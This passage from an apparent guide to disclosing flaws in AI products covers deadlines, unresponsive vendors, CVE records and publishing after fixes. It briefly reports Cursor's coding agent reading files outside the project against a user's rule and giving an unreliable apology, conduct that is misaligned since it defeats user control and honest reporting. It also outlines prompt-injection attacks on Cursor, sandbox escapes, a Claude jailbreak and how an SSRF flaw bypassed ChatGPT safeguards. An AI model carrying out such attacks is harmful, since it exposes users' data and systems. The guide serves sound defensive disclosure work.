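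Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer projects had taken no more than 30 days to fix each flaw the team reported to them in 2026, except for one that took 31. This is good evidence that volunteers can meet the deadline when they get a few carefully prepared reports, but weaker evidence about what happens when reports arrive in bulk. By 2 November, Anthropic knew of patches for only about 12% of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. Some of those reports were recent, and some maintainers may have fixed a flaw without telling Anthropic, but the gap is large. For overloaded projects, the pace of reports probably matters more than the deadline. Anthropic says it will keep agreeing on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings, and will include a patch where it can.

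Large companies can also struggle to meet a shorter deadline. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) covers a set of flaws in Google's Pixel phones that Project Zero reported to the Android team in November 2025. The patch took 71 days, which was well within the old deadline, but under the 60-day rule the details would have come out 11 days before the patch.

Before setting its schedule, Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. They worried that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws, that they would have to fix Project Zero's findings ahead of more severe flaws, and that vendors with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero answered the first worry by phasing the change in over more than a year. The second remains, because a fixed date gives a vendor as much reason to hurry over a moderate flaw as over a critical one.

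### Whether severity should set the date

Anthropic gives vendors less time to fix severe flaws, while Project Zero gives them the same time for all flaws. Project Zero argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. This claim seems too strong, because attackers choose where to look, and they have more reason to study code that could give them remote code execution than code that could only crash a page.

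Even if Project Zero were right about discovery, greater severity would still increase the expected harm, both from attackers finding the flaw and from the finder publishing it before a fix exists. CERT/CC's disclosure policy gives an especially serious threat as a likely reason to publish sooner, but its *Disclosure Timing* includes severe impact among the reasons to hold back.

Severity is a good reason for the vendor to work faster, but it does not determine what the finder should do if the vendor misses the deadline. A short deadline makes sense for a severe flaw if the vendor can meet it, but if the vendor clearly can't, publishing on that date exposes users to the flaw that could hurt them most.

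Project Zero's better argument is that a fixed date saves time. When severity determines the deadline, a vendor can gain time by disputing the rating. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer's rating, and maintainers have rated its findings much lower than Claude did. In practice, though, the dispute makes little difference to the deadline, because a maintainer who accepts a "high" rating and gets the 14-day extension has 44 days, one fewer than the 45 allowed for a milder flaw.

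### Dates for a hosted AI service

Most of these rules suit software that users install. The vendor of a hosted AI service applies a fix itself, so users do not need a month to install it. The finder still has reason to wait a few days while the vendor checks that the fix works and searches its logs for earlier attacks. A longer wait makes sense if the flaw is in an open-source component that other organisations run themselves.

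Publishing before a fix is riskier. Project Zero says that releasing details of a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers, because its reports usually cover only one step of an attack and the other steps take skill and time. But it concedes that some attackers wait for design and logic flaws that need little further work. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) in a chatbot is often such a flaw, since an attacker may only have to supply an address.

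A finder can set a deadline for publishing a warning instead of the full details. On the announced date, the finder would tell the public what the flaw does and how long the vendor has known about it, but would keep the method of exploiting it private until the vendor fixes it. A vendor that wants to avoid embarrassment would still have a reason to fix the flaw quickly.

For SSRF or a sandbox escape, 30 days is a reasonable starting point, with two more weeks if the vendor can show progress. The vendor controls every affected machine and can often block the attack within hours by switching off a feature. Larger repairs, such as redesigning how the sandbox connects to the network, can follow.

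A change to the model may take much longer. The vendor has to retrain it or add a filter, test the fix against reworded versions of the attack, and check that the model still handles ordinary requests correctly. AI companies have not published figures on how long this takes, so any deadline is partly a guess. CERT/CC already gives more time for changes to standards and core parts of operating systems, and a model that serves many products is similar. Ninety days seems fairer than 30 for a prompt injection that the vendor can stop only by changing the model. If the vendor can protect people by disconnecting one of the model's tools, 30 days is fair for that step.

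Some findings require repairs to both the server and the model. If hidden text in a document can make a model send requests to internal machines, the vendor may block those requests in a day but need months to make the model ignore the text. The finder can set a publication deadline of 30 days for the server flaw and 90 for the model flaw. Once the server is repaired, they can explain the server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw but withhold any wording that still works on the model, since an attacker could use it to misuse another tool.

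The vendor needs to know the publication date, but the public usually does not. CERT/CC advises finders "Don't tease", because in its experience a skilled person can find a flaw once they know which feature has it.

Finders who want to present at a conference have to plan their report around its date. Black Hat and DEF CON, two of the largest security conferences, take place in early August, and CERT/CC often sees more reports in the months before them. To allow 90 days before the talk, a finder would have to report the flaw by early May. A finder bound by OpenAI's bounty rules should report it earlier, since OpenAI may take the whole 90 days to decide whether to allow the talk.

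## When the vendor does not answer or disagrees

An AI vendor may not answer a report, may close it because staff could not reproduce the flaw, may reply that the behaviour is intended, or may acknowledge the flaw and never fix it. The finder then has to decide whom else to tell, and whether to warn users while the flaw remains unfixed. Finders who have accepted a bug bounty's confidentiality terms should reread them first, because almost every further step involves telling someone other than the vendor.

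### No answer

CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* defines a vendor as non-responsive if it has ignored repeated messages for at least two weeks and an agreed publication date has passed. If there was no agreed date, six weeks must have passed since the vendor's last reply. The finder may then publish or bring in a coordinator. CERT/CC suggests sending the vendor a copy of the text a few days before publication to give it a last chance to prepare.

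According to OX Security's *CVE-2026-63764*, George Chen privately reported a second server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw in LMDeploy, the toolkit that attackers had targeted in April, on 12 June 2026. He heard nothing, so he published the flaw on GitHub on 18 July, 36 days later. The developers added a fix to their working code on 20 July but had not released a version containing it when OX Security wrote, so anyone running the latest release was exposed to a public flaw with a severity score of 9.2 out of 10.

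OX Security calls it unacceptable to ignore a report for more than 30 days and poor practice to publish a proof of concept. Both criticisms seem fair. Operators could protect themselves without a working attack, by blocking the server's connections to internal addresses. The repair two days after publication suggests that publicity worked, but the developers may not have seen the private report. In that case, a public message asking for a security contact might have worked just as well.

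With a hosted AI service, the finder should publish less than this. A vendor that doesn't read its reports may not be watching for attacks either, so even a hint about the flaw is more dangerous than usual. If every private route has failed, the finder can publish a short warning with the product, effect and report date, and advise users to disconnect linked accounts and keep confidential files out of the service.

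A form letter makes it harder to say whether a vendor has been silent. On 17 February 2026, a finder using the name AIM-Nelson reported a jailbreak of Claude to Anthropic. In *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude*, AIM-Nelson complains of 94 days without a substantive answer. Anthropic sent two template replies on 27 February, sixteen minutes apart. It classed the report as feedback in one and forwarded it to an unnamed security team in the other. On day 58, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, and AIM-Nelson says the jailbreak still worked on it.

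This account comes only from AIM-Nelson, which offers to let only Anthropic and regulators verify the technical findings. HackerOne's dismissal of two related reports means little, because Anthropic's bounty there covers only infrastructure and code. The more serious complaint is that nobody answered at the model-safety address, where Anthropic's automatic replies direct such reports. If AIM-Nelson kept writing to Anthropic, the company met CERT/CC's definition of non-responsive on 10 April, six weeks after the template replies.

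### Reports lost in the flood

Vendors may stay silent for reasons other than bad faith. Language models make it easy to write a plausible report about a flaw that does not exist, and someone at the vendor still has to read it. In a message quoted in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (ROI AI, 2026), Jacob Bachmeyer recalled that the makers of the file-transfer tool curl had to cancel their bug bounty because of such reports. Bachmeyer added that many projects now throw away AI-written submissions, and that most maintainers have probably stopped telling senders that a report was invalid. A finder who hears nothing therefore can't tell whether the maintainers rejected the report or never read it.

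ROI AI had proposed using AI agents to filter the reports. Bachmeyer objected that a filter could discard a genuine report, leaving the flaw unfixed, and that a model prone to inventing flaws might not detect an invented one. This is a good objection to a filter that deletes reports, but a weaker one if the filter only sets the reading order. Nobody has counted how many valid reports vendors lose. OpenAI nearly lost Uzonyi's report about ChatGPT, which a reviewer closed before the company gave it top priority.

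Valid reports also add to the burden. Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, argues that language models have made flaws easier to find and report without making them equally easy to fix. Dahlman thinks publishing sooner would not help, because every emergency takes maintainers away from other repairs. A finder with ten flaws will probably get the worst one fixed sooner by reporting it first and alone.

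### Closed as not reproducible

CERT/CC's advice on 21 common problems does not cover the case where a reviewer closes a report as not reproducible. The reviewer has usually tried to reproduce the flaw, so the finder should first ask what they tried, including the type of account, the model version and the settings. If the programme's terms allow it, the finder can also ask a colleague who has not seen the flaw to follow the written steps. If the colleague cannot reproduce it either, the steps are incomplete or the finder has misunderstood the flaw.

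A vendor's failure to reproduce a flaw is a weak reason to publish it, because the vendor may be right, as OpenAI was about requilence's supposed leak. The case for publishing is stronger if an independent person has reproduced the flaw and the vendor still won't reopen the report. Even then, the finder should publish only what appeared on the screen, and say that the vendor could not reproduce it and that the cause is unknown. Users can reasonably keep medical and financial documents out of the service until someone settles the question.

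### Making a report hard to dismiss

A reviewer with hundreds of reports to read needs to see quickly what an attacker gains and how to verify the finding. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* asks for the product and version, the conditions an attack needs, and the tools the finder used. CERT/CC gives low priority to reports with neither a proof of concept nor a proposed patch, and may decline them.

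A good report first states the flaw's effect in one sentence, then gives only the steps needed to trigger it, starting from a new account. For a hosted service, the finder can add a question that the vendor can answer from its logs, such as "Did your server connect to this address at 14:02 UTC on 3 March?" If the logs show the connection, the reviewer has confirmed it without having to reproduce it.

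Finders who used AI should say so, and say what they checked by hand. They should cut any AI-generated padding, since a reviewer who has just read twenty invented reports may stop reading at the first familiar phrase. Answering technical questions promptly also helps, because someone who has only pasted in a model's output often can't do so.

### When the vendor says the behaviour is intended

Cursor disagrees with some of its users about whether its coding agent should read files outside the open project. Only a Mac permission prompt for personal folders alerted one user that the agent was searching their home folder. In *Cursor agents should be restricted from access of files outside the project*, a thread on Cursor's forum, that user asked for a way to block the agent from folders that hold keys and passwords.

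Cursor's staff answered a similar complaint in *Read files outside the project folder* by saying that the agent could read files without confirmation "by design", as the security documentation explained. In August 2026, they explained more fully in *Cursor breaks boundaries such as searching the disk or a different repository* that the product's protection for files outside the project covers creating, editing and deleting them, but not reading or searching them. The user had written a rule telling the agent to stay inside the project. Staff replied that such rules guide the model but are not enforced, and that the agent's apology for breaking the rule was not reliable evidence of what it had done.

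The users argue mainly from what they expected Cursor to do. In *Cursor was able to read_file outside project directory*, a user of a November 2025 version wrote that Cursor used to block such reads. In *Cursor violates External-File Protection*, Cursor's staff said that blocking reads from parent folders was still under discussion.

Under the CVE Program's rules, organisations that issue identifiers should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it causes surprising or poorly documented security behaviour, but they may decide otherwise if the default is well documented and widely known. Cursor's default is documented but keeps surprising people, so the rules partly support both sides. It seems best to call the setting a poor default rather than a hidden flaw. Dahlman is harsher, and cites Cursor's answer as an example of AI toolmakers "passing the buck on security".

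Cursor has fixed related behaviour that broke a protection it had promised. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32018* (2025) describes a fault that let the agent write outside the project. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-64110* describes another, fixed in version 2.0, that let a malicious agent read files the user had told Cursor to ignore. A finder who is told that a behaviour is intended should therefore look for a promise in the vendor's documentation that it breaks, or show that it harms someone other than the user. For example, a report showing that hidden text in a downloaded project could make the agent read a password and send it to a stranger would be much stronger than a complaint about file access.

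According to CERT/CC, a finder's implied obligation to the vendor ends once the vendor has reviewed a report and declined to act. Publishing in full is reasonable for an issue like Cursor's file access, because the documentation already describes it and users can protect themselves. Cursor advises users to open only the folder they need, list sensitive files in an ignore file, run commands in a stricter, sandboxed mode, and deny the program access to personal folders. Users who need strict separation should keep projects under separate accounts or on separate machines.

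A vendor may also call a real SSRF flaw in a hosted service intended behavior, perhaps because the reviewer thought the report was about ordinary web browsing. Publishing the method would then expose customers who had no part in the mistake. The finder should send a draft of the warning to someone more senior at the vendor before publishing it, and should withhold the method even if the vendor does not change its mind.

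### Accepted but not fixed

A vendor may accept a report and still not fix the flaw. Mindgard's *Disclosures*, the security firm's tally of its reports on AI products, lists 156 flaws. Vendors had accepted 132 of them and patched 98. The other 34 accepted flaws, about a quarter, had no confirmed fix, although some may be recent.

The finder's next step is to ask for a repair date and temporary protection, such as switching off the affected feature. A cooperative vendor may deserve an extension, but CERT/CC says a finder does not have to wait indefinitely for a vendor that is making no progress.

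A warning is easiest to justify when the vendor has already agreed that the flaw is real. It can state the flaw's effect, the date the vendor accepted the report, and which feature to avoid, if avoiding it would protect users. The method should stay private, because attackers who learn that the vendor confirmed the flaw will know it is worth looking for.

### The order of escalation

A finder can take the following steps in order, and stop as soon as the vendor starts to deal with the flaw:

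1. Write again in the same thread, with a one-sentence summary and a question that needs a yes or no. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within three business days, so a week is long enough to wait.
2. Try another channel at the same company, such as its security email address. Send no technical details until a person answers.
3. Take the report to an outside coordinator.
4. Ask for a CVE record, through the vendor first and then through a body that can overrule or replace it.
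5. Complain to a regulator, if the flaw has exposed personal data.
6. Publish a limited warning.

If a vendor ignored a report sent on 1 March 2027, the finder might write again on 8 March, try another channel on 15 March and go to a coordinator on 29 March. If the coordinator contacted the vendor that day and waited 45 days, it could publish on 13 May.

If attackers are already using the flaw, the finder should tell the vendor and a coordinator at once, because CERT/CC considers an embargo over at that point. The Record reports that since May 2026 CISA has also had a form for nominating entries to its public list of exploited flaws.

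### What a coordinator can and cannot do

CERT/CC typically answers requests within 24 to 48 hours, but it turns many down. It generally declines reports of flaws in software with few users and requests for only a CVE identifier. The first reason should not apply to a severe flaw in a leading chatbot. CERT/CC has taken on AI products before, and on 16 September 2026 it published a note on a flaw in Seer, an AI tool from Sentry.

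A coordinator can find the right person at the vendor, pass on a report without naming the finder, and decide to publish. If the vendor never replies, CERT/CC tries to warn other companies that depend on the product, sends the vendor a reminder, and then publishes. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* also covers AI. CISA may publish 45 days after its first attempt to reach the vendor, even if no fix exists.

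Neither organisation can use this process to order an AI company to repair its servers, hand over its logs or even reply. Hosted services are also harder to check. A coordinator can install LMDeploy and test it, but it would need the vendor's permission to attack ChatGPT, so it relies heavily on the finder's evidence. Its main source of pressure is the threat of publication, and a company that cares about its reputation will probably take a government agency's notice more seriously than a stranger's blog post.

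A finder who reports to CERT/CC keeps the right to publish. CERT/CC decides what appears on its own website, and may publish nothing, but it regards the finder as the owner of the information. The finder can also stay anonymous to the vendor by requesting this in the report.

CISA and CERT/CC used to share a reporting system called VINCE. Poireault (2026) reports in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* that CISA moved to its own version, VINCE-NT, on 17 September 2026. Since 17 November, finders who want CISA to act have had to use VINCE-NT, while CERT/CC still takes reports through VINCE.

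### Gold Eagle

The White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, on 14 July 2026 to deal with the growing number found with AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, its software takes in AI-assisted reports in bulk, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet CISA's requirements then become ordinary cases in VINCE.

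Gold Eagle gives a finder no new power over a reluctant vendor. It mainly coordinates and does not direct companies to fix flaws, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). CISA tells people to continue using VINCE for traditional disclosure, in guidance that the law firm Wiley quotes in *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Someone with one SSRF flaw in a chatbot should therefore go to VINCE-NT. Gold Eagle is more relevant to a company that has used its models to find hundreds of flaws in other people's code.

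Removing duplicates would help maintainers who now receive the same report several times, but critics doubt that it will get more flaws fixed. Luta Security, a firm that advises on disclosure programmes, compares a clearinghouse without the internal capacity to process reports to "an organism without a digestive system". Dahlman described the same shortage, and organising reports better does not add people to write fixes. The government also launched Gold Eagle without explaining how it would protect sensitive data, which matters to anyone holding details of an unfixed flaw.

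### CVE records and the llama.cpp case

A CVE record gives a disputed flaw a public identifier, which makes it hard for the vendor to ignore. But the vendor is often the first to decide whether to assign one. OpenAI issues identifiers for its own products, and Anthropic has done so since 28 July 2026, according to Callahan's *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*.

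The CVE Program's rules limit the vendor's control over whether a flaw gets an identifier. If a flaw is already public and the vendor refuses to assign an identifier, or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether the vulnerability exists. If it decides that the vulnerability does exist, it must have someone else assign the identifier within another 72 hours. The same rule applies if the vendor has announced in advance that it won't assign one. OpenAI's policy of generally not issuing identifiers for server-side flaws seems to count as such an announcement, so the finder of a published SSRF flaw in ChatGPT could ask for a ruling.

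If the flaw is still secret and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder must go through a formal dispute. A published record must name a product and normally the type or cause of the flaw, which someone withholding an SSRF finding wants to keep secret. It is safer to reserve the identifier early and publish the record after the fix.

The security company Cyera tried this route with llama.cpp, open-source software that many programs use to run language models on people's own machines. The dates come from Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*:

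| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July 2025 | Cyera reports its first flaw to the maintainers |
| 20 October 2025 | Cyera asks MITRE for CVE identifiers |
| 5 January 2026 | The first report closes without a fix |
| 7 January 2026 | Cyera reports flaws in the Android code, and the reports close the same day |
| About April 2026 | Cyera reports a flaw in the server program |
| About May 2026 | That report closes without a fix |
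| 7 May 2026 | VulnCheck reserves ten identifiers |
| 1 June 2026 | Cyera finds five of the ten flaws still unfixed |
| 7 August 2026 | Cyera publishes its findings |

MITRE issued request numbers but never the identifiers. VulnCheck's help ended months of waiting for them but did not get the remaining flaws fixed. Two of those flaws were in the server program and had severity scores of 9.2. This account comes only from Cyera and does not give the maintainers' reasons. The maintainers had some reason to close the Android reports because they had replaced that code three weeks earlier, but Cyera considers the replacement only a partial fix.

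Cyera eventually wrote and published patches for the five open flaws, which probably helped users more than the identifiers did. It also advised operators not to use the option that unloads an idle model if strangers can reach the server, and to put a login in front of the server. But Tokarev and Itach went well beyond a limited warning by explaining in detail how an attacker could exploit some of the flaws. The patches alone would have helped skilled attackers a good deal, but the explanation saved them further work, and users did not need it.

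A vendor can also fail to get an answer when a CVE record is wrong. Open WebUI, which makes a chat interface for language models, describes a record whose issuer rated the flaw low and later withdrew the record because the code was inactive. Another database still listed the flaw as remote code execution on 30 October 2026. Open WebUI had emailed the database operator's published security address in July, but the message bounced.

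### Regulators and limited publication

A regulator may be able to get information from a vendor that a coordinator cannot. In the EU, data-protection authorities can require a company to hand over information, and a company that learns of a personal-data breach must normally notify them within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A flaw that could expose data is not yet a breach, so a complaint is most useful when the finder has actually seen what appears to be someone else's data. The complaint should describe what the finder saw but leave out the steps to reproduce it.

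Regulators are less suited to handling jailbreak reports. AIM-Nelson contacted eight US regulatory and oversight bodies about Claude, but a privacy regulator has little to investigate when a jailbreak exposes nobody's personal data. Finders bound by confidentiality terms should take legal advice before they complain to a regulator.

If a finder still has to publish, the warning should leave out the full proof of concept, as CERT/CC advises, and quote the vendor's answer, even if it is a denial. If the vendor never replied, the finder can list the date and channel of each attempt to make contact. The vendor can confirm or dispute that list without revealing anything about the flaw.

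## Releasing the withheld details after a fix

Once a vendor has fixed a flaw in a hosted AI service, the exploit no longer works there, and most reasons for secrecy disappear. The finder can then publish the withheld details if the vendor's terms allow it. Before publishing, they should check that the fix works, agree on the text and date with the vendor, and remove anything that could still harm someone.

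### The custom GPT flaw in ChatGPT

Jacob Krut, a security engineer at Open Security, found a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw in ChatGPT and disclosed the details in November 2025, after OpenAI had fixed it. He found it while building a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up for a particular purpose. The maker can connect it to an outside service, such as a weather forecast, by supplying the service's address. Underhill (2025) explains in *ChatGPT Exploited Through SSRF Flaw in Custom GPT Actions* that a button for testing the connection sent the request from OpenAI's servers, which made SSRF a possibility.

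Two safeguards stopped the first attempts. ChatGPT restricted the kind of address a user could enter, and Microsoft's Azure cloud, which hosted the servers, required a sign that a request for credentials was genuine. Krut got past both because OpenAI's software checked the address the user typed but not where the connection finally led, and it let users add their own information to a request. Azure's internal credential service then issued a valid access token.

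Krut reported the flaw through Bugcrowd. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI rated it high severity and fixed it quickly, but it was unclear whether the company had paid a bounty. The token could have given access to part of the cloud infrastructure behind ChatGPT, but how much is uncertain because it depends on the token's permissions. Underhill calls the access privileged, but also reports Krut's remark that this was not the most severe flaw Krut had found.

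Neither press account includes the date of the report, the date of the repair, or how long the feature had been vulnerable. So readers can't tell how quickly OpenAI acted, or whether someone else had months to find the same flaw.

### Checking the fix and its close variants

When the vendor announces a fix, the finder should repeat the original test if the programme's rules still allow it. A failed attack is some evidence that the fix works, but the vendor may have blocked only that exact request or repaired only some of its servers.

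*Microsoft Copilot Studio SSRF* (2024), by the security company Tenable, describes a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw in Microsoft's tool for building custom assistants. Tenable reported the flaw on 21 June 2024 and a potential bypass on 2 July. On 18 July it noticed that Microsoft had installed fixes, but Microsoft replied on 23 July that it was still rolling them out. If Tenable had published the details on 18 July, attackers could have used them wherever the fixes had not yet arrived.

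A close variant is the same mistake in a slightly different place. For SSRF in a chatbot, the finder can check whether another way of writing a forbidden address gets through, and whether other features that fetch web pages have the same fault. These tests need the same permission and restraint as the first one. The finder should also ask whether the vendor repaired the code that all these features share or only the feature in the report. If a variant works, the finder should file a new report and keep the details of the original flaw private until the vendor has fixed both.

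In August 2025, a flaw involving a settings file in Cursor, an AI coding tool, became public. GCVE's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025), an entry in a European vulnerability database, describes another flaw that appeared in October. Cursor's protection for sensitive files, including that settings file, handled upper- and lower-case letters incorrectly. Anyone who had read the August details already knew that the file was a good target.

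When one report covers several flaws, each needs separate confirmation. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes two independent ways in which hidden instructions could get code out of Cursor's sandbox. Cursor released version 3.0 with fixes for both on 2 April 2026, but had confirmed only one by then and did not confirm the other until 1 June. Ravia's team at the security firm Cato Networks waited for both confirmations before publishing.

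Variants can exist in competitors' products too. Ravia's article ends with an announcement that the team is disclosing vulnerabilities in all popular coding agents. Someone who had just read how the attacks on Cursor worked could reasonably try similar ones on the other agents. The announcement added very little to the article, and the team could have made it after the other vendors had fixed their products.

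### Agreeing on the text and the date

A vendor reviewing a draft can catch mistakes that the finder can't check, such as a wrong explanation of the cause, and point out details that would help attackers exploit a system it hasn't fixed yet. The finder should send the complete text, ask for comments by a set date, and get in writing any consent the terms require. The vendor can reasonably ask the finder to correct a date or remove an internal address, but not to remove criticism of its slow response, although a finder bound by a consent clause may have little power to refuse.

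Both sides should also agree on who publishes first. On 31 July 2024, Microsoft gave Tenable the details of its planned CVE record and promised to say when it would appear. A week later, Tenable found that Microsoft had already published it. Tenable asked for an explanation twice, described the reply as "lackluster", and released its own advisory on 20 August.

The harm was small because the fix was complete by then, but the two accounts are hard to match. GCVE's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2024) lists Microsoft's record as CVE-2024-38206, while Tenable's advisory gives a different number, so readers who search for one number may never find the other account. A finder can avoid this by exchanging final texts, including the identifier, with the vendor and having their own version ready to publish by the day the fix is complete.

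Before publishing the text, the finder has to remove personal data and credentials. An access token like Krut's normally expires, but the finder should ask the vendor to cancel it anyway, because an old token may still work. Screenshots need the most care. They may show an account number, another browser tab or a customer's name, and blurred text is sometimes still readable, so covering the text with a solid block or recreating the image with invented values is safer. Logs can contain cookies, which may let whoever holds them use someone else's account.

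### Which details to publish

After a fix, the best test for releasing a withheld detail is whether anyone can use it for protection. The table applies this test to a flaw in a hosted AI service.

| Detail | Use for defenders | Use for attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Other companies can look for the same mistake | They can try it on companies that have not looked |
| Effect | Customers can judge what was at risk | Almost none |
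| Affected period | Customers can check their own logs and replace keys | None |
| Timeline of report, reply and fix | The public can judge the vendor's speed | None |
| Ready-made exploit | Testers can try it on similar software they are allowed to test | A working attack on similar software |
| Names and addresses of internal machines | None outside the vendor | A map for the next attack |
| Tokens and personal data | None | Access to systems, or harm to the people concerned |

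The cause of a vulnerability matters most to other AI companies. Underhill drew advice from Krut's finding for anyone building a similar product, such as limiting which services a server may contact, blocking access to the cloud's credential service, and giving each machine so few permissions that a stolen token is little use. A developer can follow this advice without seeing the exact request that Krut sent.

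The advice was not new, because Tenable had published a Copilot Studio flaw with the same two weaknesses in August 2024, about 15 months before the ChatGPT flaw became public. In both products, a check covered only the first address, and users could interfere with the information that accompanied a request. BeyondMachines' *SSRF vulnerability in ChatGPT Custom GPTs actions exposes Azure cloud infrastructure* calls Krut's finding a classic web application flaw that has nothing to do with AI. Publishing the cause of a flaw can help other companies avoid the same mistake, but only if someone there reads the account and tests their own product.

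The affected period is harder to establish, because usually only the vendor knows when the faulty code went into use. A finder who cannot get that date can still give a minimum period: "The flaw existed from at least 3 March 2027, when we found it, until the vendor fixed it on 9 March." If the vendor has searched its logs for earlier attacks, the account should give the result, name the vendor as its source and include how far back the logs went. Finding no evidence of misuse is much less reassuring if the logs go back only 30 days and the flaw was two years old.

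The ready-made exploit is the most disputed detail to release. Other researchers can use it to confirm the finding, and it may save a tester an hour or two. But once a hosted service is fixed, the exploit no longer works on it, so its main remaining use is against other products. A description of the cause is nearly as useful to competent defenders and less useful to unskilled attackers.

### When users have to install the fix

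Publishing is riskier when the AI product runs on users' own computers. The Cursor flaw of August 2025, for example, let an outsider run code on a programmer's machine through prompt injection. Hidden instructions in a message could make Cursor's agent change a settings file, and Cursor would then run a command the attacker had chosen, all without the user's approval.

Abu (2025) writes in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* that the security firm Aim Labs reported the flaw on 7 July and Cursor added a patch to its code the next day. Abu published the details and a demonstration on 1 August, 25 days after the report. Unlike Krut's method, which OpenAI's repair had made useless for everyone, Abu's still worked on every copy of Cursor that its owner had not updated.

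The instructions to users were also inconsistent. Abu wrote that version 1.3 contained the fix. The official CVE record, MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), appeared four days later. It gives the flaw a severity score of 8.6 out of 10 and lists every version before 1.3.9 as vulnerable. Someone who followed Abu's article and updated only to 1.3 may therefore have remained exposed. When SC Media covered the flaw, Cursor had not yet posted its own advisory, so readers had no official version number to compare with Abu's.

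For installed software, the finder and vendor should first publish the product's name, the vulnerability's effect and the exact version that contains the fix. They should also give a workaround for users who cannot update immediately. In Cursor's case, that could have been disconnecting the agent from chat channels where strangers can post. The finder can publish the technical details later, when more people have updated.

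Ravia's team waited much longer than Abu. Its article on the two sandbox escapes, each scored 9.8, appeared on 1 July 2026, 90 days after version 3.0 came out. The delay gave users time to update, though it seems to have come partly from waiting for Cursor's confirmation and the CVE identifiers rather than from a plan to give them that time. The article gives file locations and the precise conditions for each escape, although users needed only the version number, and some people are still on an old version after 90 days.

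### CVE records for hosted services

A flaw in installed software usually gets a CVE record, because users and system administrators need to know which versions to replace. Whether a flaw in a hosted service gets one depends on the vendor.

OpenAI generally assigns a CVE identifier to an exploitable and important flaw in software it distributes. It may reserve the identifier while it is still working on the fix, and it credits the finder by name or alias on request. It generally does not reserve identifiers for flaws on its servers, and it does not assign them for misconfigurations. OpenAI's disclosure page lists public CVE records, so a flaw without a record isn't listed there.

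Krut's flaw got no CVE identifier, according to BeyondMachines. OpenAI's policy may not have been the reason, because it is dated 20 November 2025, a week after Underhill's article. But the same flaw would probably get no identifier today. The public knows about the flaw because Krut wrote it up and journalists reported it. A company that tracks its suppliers' flaws through the CVE catalogue would have missed it.

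Microsoft handled a similar flaw differently. MITRE's *Azure OpenAI Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025) is the CVE record for an SSRF flaw in the Microsoft service that lets businesses use OpenAI's models. Microsoft reserved the identifier, CVE-2025-53767, on 9 July 2025 and published the record on 7 August. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10, and an attacker could exploit it without an account or any action by a user.

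Customers had nothing to install. In its advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *Azure OpenAI Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), Microsoft said that it had already fully mitigated the flaw and that the record's purpose was "to provide further transparency". It also said that nobody had previously exploited or disclosed the flaw. A Microsoft employee is credited with finding it, so outsiders would probably never have heard of it without the record.

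However, the record's description only repeats its title. A customer can learn that the flaw was severe, that it was SSRF and that Microsoft has fixed it, but not which feature had it, when it began or what data an attacker could have reached. GCVE's *Azure Front Door Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) has the same kind of description for a flaw in another Microsoft cloud service, so the practice has continued. Microsoft's Copilot Studio record was slightly better. It included one sentence explaining that a logged-in attacker could bypass the SSRF protection and obtain sensitive information, and Tenable's advisory supplied the rest of the details.

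Microsoft has acknowledged that some customers don't want to spend time on flaws that require no action from them, and it added a filter that lets them hide these records. This answers the usual complaint that such records are clutter, and gives other vendors a good reason to publish them.

Microsoft's practice covers only flaws that Microsoft accepts. Windows Report's *Researcher Claims Microsoft Silently Patched Azure Backup for AKS Vulnerability* describes a 2026 dispute over Justin O'Leary's report that someone with a minor backup role could take control of a customer's group of cloud machines. Microsoft rejected the report on 13 April, saying the attacker would already need administrator access, which O'Leary denies. The coordinator CERT/CC validated the finding three days later and planned to publish it on 1 June.

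That publication never happened. According to *Microsoft rejects critical Azure vulnerability report, no CVE issued*, Microsoft staff advised MITRE on 4 May not to assign an identifier, and CERT/CC later closed the case because the CVE Program's hierarchy left the decision to Microsoft. O'Leary believes Microsoft then fixed the flaw silently, but Microsoft denies changing the product. A vendor that issues identifiers for its own product has a conflict of interest in such a case, and outsiders have no record they can use to judge who is right.

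### Google's automatic publication

Under a new rule, Google will publish whole reports that are submitted on or after 1 December 2026 and earn at least $10,000. It will wait until at least 30 days after the fix and at least 7 days after it has issued the reward and told the researcher. Google will make its own privacy edits and consider the researcher's. The rule excludes special events and grants that may involve unreleased products.

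Whether this rule covers a flaw in an AI product depends on which reward programme the flaw belongs to. The rule applies to Google's main programme, the "Google & Alphabet VRP", and the announcement does not name the separate AI programme that Google launched in 2025. The main programme still covers Google's web services in general, including almost everything under google.com and deepmind.com in the February 2025 version of Google's rules. An SSRF flaw in the web software around Gemini should therefore be published automatically if it earns a large enough reward, while a prompt injection that belongs in the AI programme apparently would not be.

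Because one panel decides the rewards for both kinds of report, a researcher with a mixed finding may not know in advance which rule applies. Anyone who needs to keep part of a report private should ask Google before submitting it.

The $10,000 threshold keeps trivial reports out of the public list, but it would also leave out some serious flaws at companies that pay less. When Krut's finding became public, the highest reward OpenAI had publicly listed since May 2025 was $5,000, and its average reward over the previous three months was under $800. Under Google's rule, OpenAI would have published none of those reports. Google hopes other vendors will adopt the idea, and a threshold based on severity would work better for them.

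### What vendors must tell authorities and users

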